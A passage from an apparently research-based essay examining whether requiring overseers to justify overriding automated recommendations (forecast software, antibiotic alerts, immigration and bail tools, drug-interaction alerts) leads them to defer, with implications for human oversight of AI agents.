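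Banning small adjustments made people less accurate overall, although it reduced needless changes in ordinary months. The ban was meant to allow the large changes that promotions called for, but students under the ban tried to adjust only 64.9% of forecasts in promotion months, compared with 76.0% in the unrestricted group. Some students got round the ban by making their adjustments bigger. When the software refused a small change in a rumour month, students enlarged it two thirds of the time, and 78.6% of these enlarged changes failed to improve the forecast.

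Nobody in this experiment had to give a reason, so it is only indirect evidence about the effects of requiring one. But it shows that an obstacle meant to stop trivial changes can also discourage important ones. An overseer who has to justify blocking a doubtful command might also describe the danger as greater than she believes it is, which would be the equivalent of the enlarged adjustment.

The advice was less harmful but easy to ignore. When the software warned students against changing a forecast in an ordinary month, they went ahead 77% of the time, even though they had to click a button to confirm the change. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that people may resent a challenge to a decision they have already made, and that earlier advice might work better. The developer's box has the same problem because it opens after she clicks No.

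The software also gave advice when students had left the forecast alone. In promotion months, it suggested that they reconsider, and they then changed the forecast 48% of the time. Of those changes, 61% improved the forecast. A prompt that appeared only when students tried to change the forecast couldn't have produced these improvements.

*Judgmental adjustments*, part of an online textbook from OTexts, advises forecasters to document and justify their changes because this makes it harder to override the statistical forecast. Companies seem to find recording reasons difficult. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey, 69% of firms claimed to record a reason for every adjustment, but none of the four companies they observed collected this information effectively.

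### Explaining an antibiotic prescription

The largest trials of a one-sided requirement took place in American doctors' offices. Viruses cause most coughs, colds and cases of bronchitis, and antibiotics don't work against viruses. Needless prescriptions can cause side effects, and they help resistant bacteria spread. In *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (2013), Persell, Friedberg and colleagues suspected that many doctors knew the guidelines but prescribed antibiotics anyway, partly because they felt pressure from patients. More education wouldn't help much with that, so the researchers designed an "accountable justification".

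The requirement works through the electronic record in which a doctor enters the diagnosis and orders medicines. If she orders an antibiotic for a common cold, for example, an alert briefly summarizes the guideline. If she still wants to prescribe, she ticks a box and types a reason, with no ready-made answers to choose from. The alert states that her reason will go into the patient's record, where other clinicians can see it. If she leaves the space empty, the record will contain the sentence "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If she cancels the antibiotic, she doesn't have to give a reason and the sentence doesn't appear.

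The doctor can therefore always prescribe. Typing a few words takes little time, and leaving the space empty takes none, so the main deterrent is probably exposure to colleagues' judgement. Persell and colleagues expected the alert to work partly through this exposure, and also by signalling what good doctors do and making it less trouble to follow the guideline. They designed it to change what doctors prescribed and didn't rely on it to make them examine patients more closely.

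The researchers first tried the alert at one clinic in Chicago, with 27 doctors and one nurse practitioner. They also tested a list of alternative treatments and a monthly email comparing each clinician with the colleagues who prescribed least, and they randomly assigned the clinicians to every possible combination of the three measures, including none. An email might include the words "You are not a top performer."

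*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016), a pilot trial, found no sign that requiring clinicians to justify antibiotic prescriptions reduced unneeded prescribing. Across all participants, the rate of prescribing at visits that didn't call for antibiotics fell from 24.7% in the year before the trial to 5.2% during it. It fell from 22.2% to 4.7% among those who had to justify prescriptions and from 29.4% to 5.9% among those who didn't. After adjustment for earlier prescribing, the odds of an antibiotic being prescribed were almost the same with the requirement as without it (an odds ratio of 0.98). The trial was so small that its results were compatible with the requirement cutting the odds by more than half or more than doubling them.

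Merely taking part in the trial seems to have changed how the clinicians prescribed. All of them completed a short course on the guidelines, were paid and knew that researchers were watching their prescriptions. The prescribing rate of ten doctors at the same clinic who weren't in the trial fell much less, from 35.3% to 28.6%. By the end, participants prescribed so few unnecessary antibiotics that an alert could hardly have reduced the number further.

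### The large trial and what happened afterwards

The main trial lasted 18 months and covered 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) published the results in the medical journal JAMA as *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*. They assigned whole practices to the three measures, alone or in combination, and found no sign that any measure strengthened or weakened another. The table gives their estimates of how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics at visits that didn't call for them.

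| | Start | Month 18 | Fall, in percentage points | Extra fall compared with control practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | 11.0 | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 16.0 | 5.0 (not significant) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 18.1 | 7.0 |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 16.3 | 5.2 |

Unnecessary prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% in the practices that required a justification, but it also fell by 11 percentage points in the control practices, which did not require one. The requirement therefore accounted for a reduction of about seven points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 9.1 points. A manager who saw only the first fall would have credited the requirement with more than twice that effect. In an editorial summarised in The Hospitalist's *Even modest reductions are important*, the paediatrician Jeffrey Gerber pointed out that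 clinicians in the control group knew that somebody was monitoring their prescribing. They may have cut back for that reason, in which case the trial could understate what the measures would achieve in practices that nobody was monitoring.

After 18 months, prescribing was still much lower than in control practices, so clinicians hadn't simply learned to enter a reason and prescribe as before. This longer follow-up is useful evidence for override logs because the students in Tao and colleagues' experiment gave reasons in only one session.

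But the effect faded after the researchers removed the alert. USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* reports that 12 months later, the prescribing rate at these visits had risen from 6.1% to 10.2% among clinicians who had worked with the justification alert. In control practices the rate fell from about 14% to 12%, so the gap between the two groups shrank from roughly eight percentage points to two. Among clinicians who had received peer comparisons, the rate rose only from 4.8% to 6.3%. According to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, peer comparison was the only one of the three measures that still had a significant advantage over the control group.

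If giving reasons had taught clinicians to make better decisions, more of the improvement should have lasted after the alert was removed. The relapse fits better with the alert deterring clinicians from departing from the guideline while it was in place, although some may just have needed a regular reminder of the guideline. An organisation could keep the requirement permanently, as Linder, who led the follow-up, suggested clinics might, but it shouldn't count on overseers continuing to make better decisions if the requirement is removed.

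### A default worth following

The researchers counted fewer antibiotic prescriptions as an improvement because doctors already had strong evidence that patients with these diagnoses didn't need them. They also switched off the alert for patients whose records listed conditions such as heart failure or chronic lung disease, which might make the guideline inapplicable. This removed many cases in which a doctor would have had good reason to depart from it. Most of the remaining departures were likely to be mistakes, so the researchers could use the rate of departures to measure how good the decisions were.

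The result of Goodwin's experiment also depended on a good default. Earlier research had found that people kept changing reliable statistical forecasts, so there were many needless changes to prevent. His later experiment shows how quickly a good default can become a bad one, since the statistical forecast was the best choice in ordinary months but the worst during promotions.

An organisation can't assume that its AI agent's proposals are as dependable as a medical guideline. The guideline rests on years of research into the same few illnesses, whereas the agent may have worked out its plan for a developer's folders a minute earlier. If the agent is often wrong in ways that the overseer can recognise, a rule that halves overrides could allow a lot of harm. Whether the rule helps on balance depends on how much worse missed errors are than wrongful overrides. An agent may still be very reliable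 at one type of task, such as sorting routine invoices, and the trials are a better guide there. The organisation would first have to measure that reliability by checking the agent's actions against the facts, not by counting how often overseers agree.

Doctors and overseers may also have different motives for departing from the default. A doctor who prescribes to satisfy an insistent patient has a reason she would rather not put in writing, so having to write it down discourages the prescriptions the researchers wanted to prevent. The developer's fact about the finance report is easy to write down, so a requirement might not deter her much. It would be more likely to deter the engineer who senses that a command is wrong but can't yet say why. Armstrong and colleagues cite a review which found that adjusting forecasts helped in six of eight studies where people knew the field, but in only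 one of seven where they didn't. An obstacle to overriding therefore does more harm when the overseers are experts.

The antibiotic alert required doctors to give a reason for acting, whereas a reason requirement for overrides makes overseers justify stopping an action. An overseer who drops an override lets the agent act, perhaps irreversibly, while a patient whose doctor drops a prescription can come back for treatment if she gets worse. A requirement closer to the one in the antibiotic trial would start from a rule against deleting shared data and make the developer write a reason before letting the agent do it. The trial supports that kind of requirement at least as well as it supports requiring reasons for refusals.

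### Did people drop departures they should have made?

In Goodwin's experiment, people were no less likely to make beneficial adjustments when they had to give a reason. This is the most encouraging result for a one-sided requirement, but it comes from one small experiment in which people did a simple forecasting task and chose their reasons from a menu. The ban on small adjustments also later deterred useful changes in a similar task.

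In the Chicago antibiotic pilot, Persell and colleagues checked for harm by looking for patients who hadn't received an antibiotic and who returned within 30 days with a diagnosis of a bacterial infection. They found 18 such visits. A doctor on the research team, who didn't know which measures each clinician had worked under, reviewed the records and judged that an antibiotic at the first visit might have helped in eight cases. None of those eight patients died or had a prolonged hospital stay, and the cases were evenly spread across the groups. Eight cases were too few to detect a modest difference between groups, and the review didn't establish whether any clinician had wanted to prescribe an antibiotic but decided against it because of the alert.

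Meeker and colleagues made a similar check in the large trial. Return visits for possible bacterial infections were significantly more common in practices that had both the justification and peer comparison than in control practices, at about 1.4% against 0.4%. The other groups showed no significant increase. This suggests that strong pressure to follow even a good default may have harms that the prescribing rate doesn't show. It doesn't prove that earlier antibiotics would have prevented those infections, and the effect of the justification can't be separated from that of the peer comparison emails. Counting return visits would also miss patients who went to another doctor or recovered slowly at home.

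## Do reason requirements make officials defer to the recommended decision?

The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, has used a requirement much like the developer's in its everyday work. Its software, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), searches the records of people who may have no right to stay in the country and recommends what staff should do next about each person. Caseworkers have to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one.

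IPIC applies fixed "business rules" that include or exclude certain kinds of case. It doesn't learn from data and isn't an AI agent, but a caseworker reviewing its recommendations is in a similar position to someone overseeing an agent, and mistakes can seriously harm people. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained redacted training guides through freedom of information requests. The guides cover rules for preparing removals from the country, tracing people who have lost contact with the authorities and moving people to digital reporting. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* also cites a Home Office response to inspectors, which listed "detention on reporting" among the actions that IPIC would recommend at reporting centres.

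### Accepting and rejecting in IPIC

The Home Office's *Identify & Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC)* (2023), a manual for managers working on removals, describes how users accept or reject a recommendation. To accept one, the user clicks Accept, then Submit to confirm that any updates are in the main case system. To reject one, the user clicks Reject, ticks one or more reasons, explains them in a box and clicks Confirm. The explanation is meant to help identify faults in the rules or the data.

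It isn't clear how much a caseworker must write. The manual tells users to explain their reasons, but Privacy International describes the text box, which is presumably for reasons not on the list, as optional. If it is optional, a tick may be enough, as in Goodwin's forecasting experiment.

Accepting the recommendation is the only one of the caseworker's three choices that needs no reason. A caseworker who is unsure can't avoid the form by putting the case on hold, because that requires a reason and an explanation too. The Home Office also warns users not to routinely put cases on hold as a way to manage their work.

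Staff also have more time to reverse a rejection than an acceptance. Under the removal rules, they can change the decision on an accepted recommendation while it stays on its tab for five days, and on a rejected one for 20. The guide for digital reporting has the same time limits. Privacy International found an instruction in it to reverse an acceptance only if it was a mistake, but no guidance on when to reverse a rejection.

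Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* argues that these features push officials towards accepting recommendations, especially when they have backlogs and demanding targets. The group also says that thousands of people have had the wrong name, photograph or immigration status in Home Office records. A caseworker who doesn't look beyond the recommendation could easily miss such an error.

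Accepting a recommendation also creates work, however, because staff still have to enter the action in the main case system. A caseworker who wants to go home early might therefore prefer to reject the recommendation on a case that would take hours to progress. The manual also tells users that they must check other Home Office systems before making any decision in IPIC, but a caseworker who skips this check and accepts the recommendation leaves no explanation that could reveal the omission.

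The Home Office defended IPIC during a dispute over which documents it had to release. *Decision notice* (2024), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection and freedom of information regulator, records the Home Office's response. The Home Office said that a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect a migrant, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, and that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. The ICO accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC as a tool that only makes recommendations.

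This reply doesn't rule out the pressure that worries Privacy International. A ministry without a target for acceptances can still expect staff to get through a certain number of cases a day, which gives them a reason to choose the quicker button. A caseworker can also review every recommendation without examining it closely. The ICO was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold information, so it didn't need to find out how carefully people reviewed cases.

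Privacy International made a separate data protection complaint on 18 August 2025. It argued that "design nudges" and limited guidance leave so little real human involvement that some decisions may count as fully automated, which British law restricts. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the ICO, the data protection regulator, was looking into the complaint. The ICO had announced no outcome by early December 2026. Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, still lists the tool among those the Home Office is trialling or using.

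The public doesn't know how often caseworkers accept IPIC's recommendations, but the Home Office does, or could find out in minutes. Its managers can download reports that count acceptances, rejections and holds, and the spreadsheets show who made each decision and whether anyone later changed it. But an acceptance rate alone wouldn't show the form's effect. To measure that, the Home Office would have to compare similar teams with and without the form. It told Privacy International that it tests a random sample of data from its rules each year, but it isn't clear that this tests whether caseworkers notice errors.

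### Releasing people the tool said to detain

American immigration officers use a comparable tool, and an inspector has counted how often they depart from it. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security introduced a risk assessment for people held by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). It assesses whether they might be dangerous or abscond, and helps officers decide whether to detain or release them. Koulish and Evans (2022) write in *Punishing with Impunity* that the department intended the assessment to reduce detention.

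HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* summarises the department's inspector general's June 2024 report on the tool. Over two financial years, the tool recommended detaining 339,478 people. Officers released 11,754 of them, or about 3.5%. The inspectors reviewed a sample of 266 of these releases and found that 190 (71%) lacked a sufficient justification.

The effort of writing can't easily explain this very low departure rate, since most officers who did depart got away with writing too little. ICE's supervision was also weak. The office in charge of the assessments had disbanded in January 2017, and ICE never gave the job to another office. There is also no figure for how often officers would have released people if nobody had expected them to justify it.

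The 3.5% doesn't show whether the releases were good decisions either. The tool rated almost all of these people as a high flight risk, and 328 as a high risk to public safety. But ICE processed 273,220 people in the 2023 financial year and had funding for an average of 25,000 detention beds a day, so it may have released some of the high-risk people for lack of space. That would be an honest reason for release whether or not the tool was right.

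Officers could also avoid choosing whether to follow a recommendation by not running the tool. ICE did not carry out the assessment for 43% of the people it detained in 2022 and 33% in 2023. In 2023 the completion rate ranged from 24.7% in Denver to 100% in Newark and New York. Cases without an assessment don't appear in the departure rate because there was no recommendation to depart from. Any organisation that measures overrides also needs to know how many decisions bypass the system.

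The inspectors sampled only people whom officers had released against the tool's advice. An officer reading the report would learn that inspectors can review such a release but probably won't review a decision to detain someone on the tool's advice. The inspector general recommended a formal policy on documenting decisions, "especially when deviating" from the tool, and ICE agreed.

A low departure rate is even less reassuring if someone has changed what the tool recommends by default. Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had altered the tool in 2017 so that it no longer recommended release. Officers who followed such a tool would be carrying out a policy of detention, regardless of the evidence in each case.

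### American judges and written departures

Sentencing offers a longer record, because federal judges in the United States have worked with guidelines since 1987. The guidelines use the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's criminal history to produce a range of prison terms. Judges must give some reasons for every sentence, but the burden is much heavier for a sentence outside the range, where the law demands more specific reasons.

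In 2003, Congress made it harder for US judges to depart from the federal sentencing guidelines. It required judges to give specific written reasons for departures, told appeal courts to review departures afresh, and instructed the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, to make departures rarer. The Commission's *Final Report on the Impact of United States v. Booker on Federal Sentencing* (2006) shows that about 65% of sentences fell within the guideline range in 2002 and about 72% did in the first part of 2004.

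In January 2005, the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker* and ended the fresh review of departures, but judges still had to explain departures in writing. About 62% of sentences fell within the guideline range over the following year, and roughly half did by the mid-2010s.

Judges departed from the range more often after 2005, once the guidelines stopped binding them and appeal courts became less likely to overturn a departure. If writing reasons had been the main obstacle, most judges should have stayed within the range. Much of the reason requirement's effect therefore seems to have come from review by appeal courts, which is consistent with what Stiglitz found in his experiments on abuse of trust. The figures are only a rough guide to what judges wanted, because prosecutors ask for many of the lower sentences, often to reward defendants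 who cooperate.

In Virginia's state courts, a judge who sentences outside the state's guidelines must file a written explanation, but a defendant can't appeal on the ground that the judge failed to follow the guidelines or explain the departure. Judges have nonetheless stayed within the guidelines in about four cases out of five. This rate can't be fairly compared with an earlier one because the modern guidelines took effect in 1995 together with the abolition of parole. Judges may also comply because the guidelines draw on past sentencing practice and because the state legislature, which created the system, decides whether judges keep their jobs.

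Another part of the Virginia system provides a more telling contrast. There, a risk assessment recommends some non-violent offenders for an alternative to prison or jail. Judges who impose the ordinary prison or jail term instead do not have to explain why, because the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission still counts the sentence as compliant. The Commission's annual reports show that judges choose an alternative for only around four in ten of the offenders recommended for one.

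Judges thus followed the part of the system that required an explanation for departing much more often than the part that didn't, as we would expect if the requirement caused deference. But the difference could also have other causes. An alternative sentence needs a place on a local programme, and a judge who chooses one risks the offender committing another crime when he would otherwise have been locked up.

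### Kentucky's short-lived obedience

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk assessment in bail decisions and made release without a money bond the default for defendants with low or moderate risk. A judge who wanted money bail for such a defendant had to give a reason, but a few words were enough.

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that judges changed their practice sharply when the law took effect, then drifted back towards their old habits. If they had always followed the recommendations, about 90% of defendants would have qualified for immediate release without money bail, but judges granted this to about 29% at the first bail decision. The number of people who got out before trial rose only slightly.

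Kentucky's one-sided requirement did not produce deference, since judges overrode the default in most cases. They only had to give a brief phrase to do what they thought was prudent. The decline over time resembles the fading effect of the antibiotic alert, except that Kentucky's requirement was still in force.

*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) also found that judges were more likely to override the lenient default for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores. Having to give a reason didn't prevent this. A reason such as "flight risk" can apply to defendants of either race, so a reader who sees one file at a time can't tell whether a judge has used it more readily for one group.

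The 2011 law also reduced penalties for some drug offences, and Kentucky switched to a different risk assessment in 2013. These changes make it harder to estimate how much the new default altered bail decisions, but they don't change the finding that judges departed from the default most of the time, even though they had to explain why.

### Who gets the blame?

ICE officers rarely departed from advice to detain, while Kentucky judges often departed from advice to release. The two systems differ in many ways, but officials in both leaned towards the decision less likely to bring them trouble. Everyone can see who released a person who goes on to commit a serious crime, but nobody finds out whether a detained person would have behaved well.

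This helps explain why reason requirements seem to have a strong effect in some places and a weak one in others. The form adds to existing pressure to follow the default when the default is also the safer choice for the official's career. But if following the default exposes the official to blame, as in Kentucky, that risk easily outweighs the burden of filling out a short form.

A recommendation can change who gets the blame. Albright's later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), compares cases in which Kentucky judges received explicit recommendations with cases in which they did not. A lenient recommendation made judges substantially more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that judges who follow the official advice look less culpable when a released defendant commits a crime. This fits with the small rise in releases that Stevenson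 found, since protection from blame may be enough to change decisions in borderline cases but not in most others.

Officials admit to protecting themselves in this way. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2019), in *C. Y. A.*, surveyed 950 managers in a public administration about defensive decisions, in which a manager protects themselves by knowingly picking an option that is worse for the organisation. The managers said that about a quarter of their most important decisions were defensive. The true share could be higher, because people may under-report unflattering behaviour.

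Experiments with members of the public suggest that the fear of blame is often justified. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave about 2,000 American adults a story in which an AI system advised a doctor and the patient then came to harm. When the AI had recommended standard treatment, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice and providing standard treatment did not similarly improve participants' judgements of the doctor.

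In a later experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025), mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, compared with about 73% when an AI system had correctly flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. Telling jurors how often the system raised false alarms made them more forgiving. Neither experiment tested a requirement that doctors write down why they disagreed, so they can't show whether a good written reason protects the doctor or helps the patient's lawyer.

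The formula from McLaughlin and Spiess shows how much this could matter. In the earlier example, the overseer's loss was 1 for a wrongful override, 10 for a missed error and 1 for writing a reason, so she blocked actions that she thought had more than an 18% chance of being wrong. If she can share the blame for a missed error with the agent, reducing her own loss to 3, her threshold rises to 2 in 4, or 50%. If colleagues also resent it when she overrides good advice, raising her loss from a wrongful override to 2, the threshold is 3 in 5, or 60%. The numbers are invented, but in this example blame raises her threshold much more than writing a reason does.

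However, writing a reason can expose an official to blame, because a critic can quote it back at them. At the Home Office, the downloaded report identifies the official whether they accepted, rejected or postponed the recommendation, but only those who rejected or postponed it have given a reason. If an official rejected a recommendation and the person concerned went on to commit a crime, an investigator could examine the named caseworker's stated judgement. It is unknown whether IPIC's users think about this, and it would be worth asking them.

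### When deference is an improvement

None of this makes deference a bad thing in itself. Some officials would make better decisions if they followed the recommendation more often.

The best evidence comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which studied bail judges in a large American city who could override an algorithm's recommendations. The researchers asked whether the overrides reflected useful knowledge that the algorithm lacked. This is hard to measure because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed court or committed a crime if released. The researchers estimated these missing outcomes by using the fact that similar cases went to judges with different habits.

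In one study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm didn't have, and to overreact less to striking events.

A requirement that discouraged the 90% from overriding would probably have improved decisions in that court, but it would also have discouraged the 10% whose overrides were worth having. An organisation that can measure individual performance would do better to identify such people and exempt them from the requirement.

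The comparison also depends on accepting the researchers' definition of a good decision, which is based on whether defendants misbehave before trial. A judge may release a mother because her children have nobody else to look after them, despite knowing that she is a slightly worse risk. Her release would count against the judge's accuracy, though many people would think it was right. A written reason could at least distinguish such a case from a bad prediction.

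The most encouraging counter-example to deference comes from child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone phones the county to report suspected child abuse or neglect, a tool uses government records to give the case a risk score, and a call worker decides whether to have it investigated. The county investigates the highest-scoring cases by default, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to override that default.

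For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Workers did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. They resisted the automation bias that is common in laboratory studies.

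Getting a supervisor to agree is surely more trouble than filling in a box, yet it didn't stop workers from recognising bad scores and overriding them. Some workers may still have dropped overrides they should have made, and the study can't show how many more they would have attempted if they could have decided alone.

The judges and the call workers faced different kinds of error. A judge who overrides a working algorithm assumes he can predict a defendant's behaviour better than a statistical model, which few people can do. A call worker who has other information, such as the details of the allegation and the family's history, may notice that a score makes no sense. The workers had also done the job before the tool existed.

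An overseer may override an agent because of a vague unease or because she knows of a specific problem. One who blocks a payment because the supplier's name makes her uneasy resembles the judges who did no better than chance, while the developer who remembers the finance report is more like the call workers. The Allegheny study suggests that an obstacle to overriding needn't stop people who can see a definite error, though it doesn't show that the obstacle helped them find one.

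### Should the agency have to give the reasons?

Green (2022) has a more basic objection to relying on overseers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examines 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies from around the world that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He concludes that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies expect. He argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security. Governments can adopt a faulty or unjustified tool because a person will supposedly catch its mistakes, and can then blame that person when mistakes get through.

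Twenty of the 41 policies restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as does the European rule from which the British rule in the IPIC complaint derives. Under such a rule, a caseworker's involvement can determine whether a decision is lawful. The agency therefore has a legal interest in showing that a person was involved, regardless of what that person contributed.

The freedom of information ruling on IPIC illustrates his concern. The ICO accepted that the tool wasn't making automated decisions, but its published reasons don't include how many recommendations staff rejected. Requiring staff to explain rejections could make the review look even more serious to an outsider while making staff less likely to actually challenge a recommendation.

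The call workers in Allegheny County are an exception to Green's pessimistic view of human ability. He wants agencies to prove that human oversight works, and doesn't propose to get rid of it. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that the planned oversight is effective. The public would then review this justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval.

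This would move the main duty to give reasons from the caseworker to the institution that chose the tool. The institution has more time, data and power to fix the problem than an official with a queue of cases. But the process would be slow, and an agency might produce a long document that nobody challenged. Green relies on public approval to prevent that, though the public may take little interest in a tool that affects only an unpopular minority.

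For IPIC, the Home Office would have to show that caseworkers reject wrong recommendations even though rejecting takes more explanation than accepting. It already collects the number of rejections and the reasons that staff tick, but it would also have to sample accepted recommendations and find out how many a careful caseworker would have rejected.

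## What do people write when a reason is compulsory?

Hospitals hold the largest archive of compulsory override reasons. When a doctor orders a medicine electronically, software checks the order against the patient's records and warns her of problems such as an allergy. In many hospitals she must give a reason to continue with the order, but not to cancel it. This requirement is one-sided, like the developer's, and doctors have given reasons under it millions of times.

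*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers two and a half years of these records from two hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The software issued 4.4 million alerts, and doctors overrode 95.2% of them. For each override, they had to choose an entry from a menu and could then type an explanation.

| What doctors entered | Share of overrides |
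|---|---|
| "Physician approved override" | 43.4% |
| "No overridden reason selected" | 37.7% |
| "Physician reviewed drug interaction" | 7.8% |
| "Physician clinical judgement" | 5.5% |
| "Physician addressed" | 3.0% |
| Other menu entries | 2.4% |
| An explanation in their own words | 0.3% |

The most common entry is uninformative, since a physician approved every one of these overrides. The second most common was an option for giving no reason, which the hospitals included in the list even though they required a reason.

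Of the few typed explanations, 68% were meaningless characters, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Others used words but barely gave a reason, such as "DR DECISOON". A few were useful. For example, anyone maintaining the software could learn from one doctor's explanation that the patient was struggling with refills due at different times and had therefore received all the prescriptions that day.

Most of these doctors probably weren't prescribing carelessly. Two clinical pharmacists checked 307 of the overrides against the patients' records and judged 79% of them appropriate. They checked similar numbers of most kinds of alert, although warnings about duplicate drugs made up four fifths of the total. Weighting their results by how often doctors overrode each kind raises the figure to about 87%, but this estimate is rough because they checked at most 40 cases of each kind.

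The pharmacists approved a much smaller share of the allergy overrides, 62% for "drug allergy" alerts and 43% for a related type called "new drug allergy". An empty reason therefore doesn't show that the decision was bad, but it doesn't help anyone find the bad ones. "Physician approved override" could be the reason given for overriding an alert about a harmless duplicate or about an allergy that the doctor had missed.

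### Do better menus produce better reasons?

Alsaidan and colleagues recommend deleting "no reason selected" and tailoring the menu to each kind of alert. Deleting the option alone would probably just lead more doctors to choose "Physician approved override". Tailoring is more promising. The paper cites a 2015 study by Dekarske and colleagues, which reported that customised menus produced more appropriate reasons.

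Some hospitals' records look better than Riyadh's. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023), doctors at another hospital said they would monitor the patient for a reaction in 33.0% of overrides and adjust the dose in 27.1%. In 25.7%, they said the patient had already tolerated the combination. They selected no reason in only 13%. The study covered a single kind of alert, so the wording of the menu may not explain the difference.

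These entries are more specific, but they may not be true. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, checked whether clinicians had done what they said they would. They reviewed 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often at primary care practices linked to two Boston hospitals. They judged 338 of the overrides appropriate, searched the patients' notes for the action the clinician had stated, and found it in 63.3% of those cases. Of the 121 appropriate overrides where the clinician had chosen "will monitor as recommended", only 35.5% had led to the monitoring.

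Some of these clinicians no doubt meant to order the test and forgot. Others may have picked the entry that closed the window fastest. The sample came from the clinicians who overrode the most, so doctors in general may follow through more often.

In 80 cases the clinician had chosen "other" and typed nothing, but the researchers found a likely reason in the notes for 87.5% of them. They confirmed a smaller share of the promises to monitor, though the standard there was stricter, because monitoring meant a particular test within a set time, whereas a likely reason could be almost anything. Still, many of the clinicians who left the entry blank evidently had a reason and had already recorded it elsewhere.

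*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts. Override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The most common reasons were that the doctor would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. For drug-interaction alerts, "will monitor" was a common reason both in a study that judged none of the overrides appropriate and in studies that judged more than 80% appropriate. Some of that spread arose because each research team set its own standard. Even so, reading the reasons would not have shown which hospitals were overriding alerts appropriately.

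A menu of specific reasons does have the advantage that somebody can check the answers. A pharmacist can compare "will monitor" with the laboratory orders, as Slight and colleagues did, but has nothing to check "physician clinical judgement" against.

People also write more when they see fewer alerts. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) describes a warning about blood pressure treatment for patients with kidney disease, which appeared only 1,243 times. Doctors typed 98 comments, a far higher rate than in Riyadh. Many gave usable reasons, such as that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug or that the doctor disagreed with the advice. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) used a language model to summarise comments like these so that hospitals could improve their alerts.

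### Templates in court

Stock reasons like "Physician approved override" also appear where officials must write whole paragraphs. Courts have long required these officials to give individual reasons, and some officials have responded with standard text.

Christine Bjornson, the claimant in *Bjornson v. Astrue* (2012), had undergone about nine operations on her brain and spine. She said she had excruciating headaches four or five days a week and spent most of the day lying down. An administrative law judge, the official who hears claims for US disability benefits, decided she could do a desk job. His decision included a paragraph that the Social Security Administration had drafted for its judges to insert. According to this template, her account of her symptoms wasn't credible to the extent that it conflicted with the judge's assessment of her ability to work.

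Judge Richard Posner, writing for a federal appeals court, objected that this "gets things backwards". The official had to decide whether to believe her about the headaches before working out whether she could hold down a job, but the template treated her ability to work as settled and used it to decide whether she was truthful. The government called the template indispensable to its overworked judges, but when the court asked the government's lawyer what the template meant, he admitted that he didn't know. The court also found the official's other reasons faulty and sent the case back.

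But later that year the same court, the Seventh Circuit, accepted a decision containing the template. In *Filus v. Astrue* (2012), a former truck driver with back pain had lost his claim. Judge Diane Wood called the template unhelpful but harmless, because the official had also given real reasons, such as that the driver did household chores and took no pain medication. The court criticised the template again in *Summers v. Colvin* (2016), and again found it harmless. The Federal Court of Canada similarly accepts repeated passages in refugee cases if they address the particular claimant's evidence.

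Courts let a decision that contains template language stand if the rest of it explains the result adequately. This is sensible for an individual decision, since an overseer who writes "not appropriate at this time" and then mentions the finance report has given a good reason. It also means an agency can keep its template for years.

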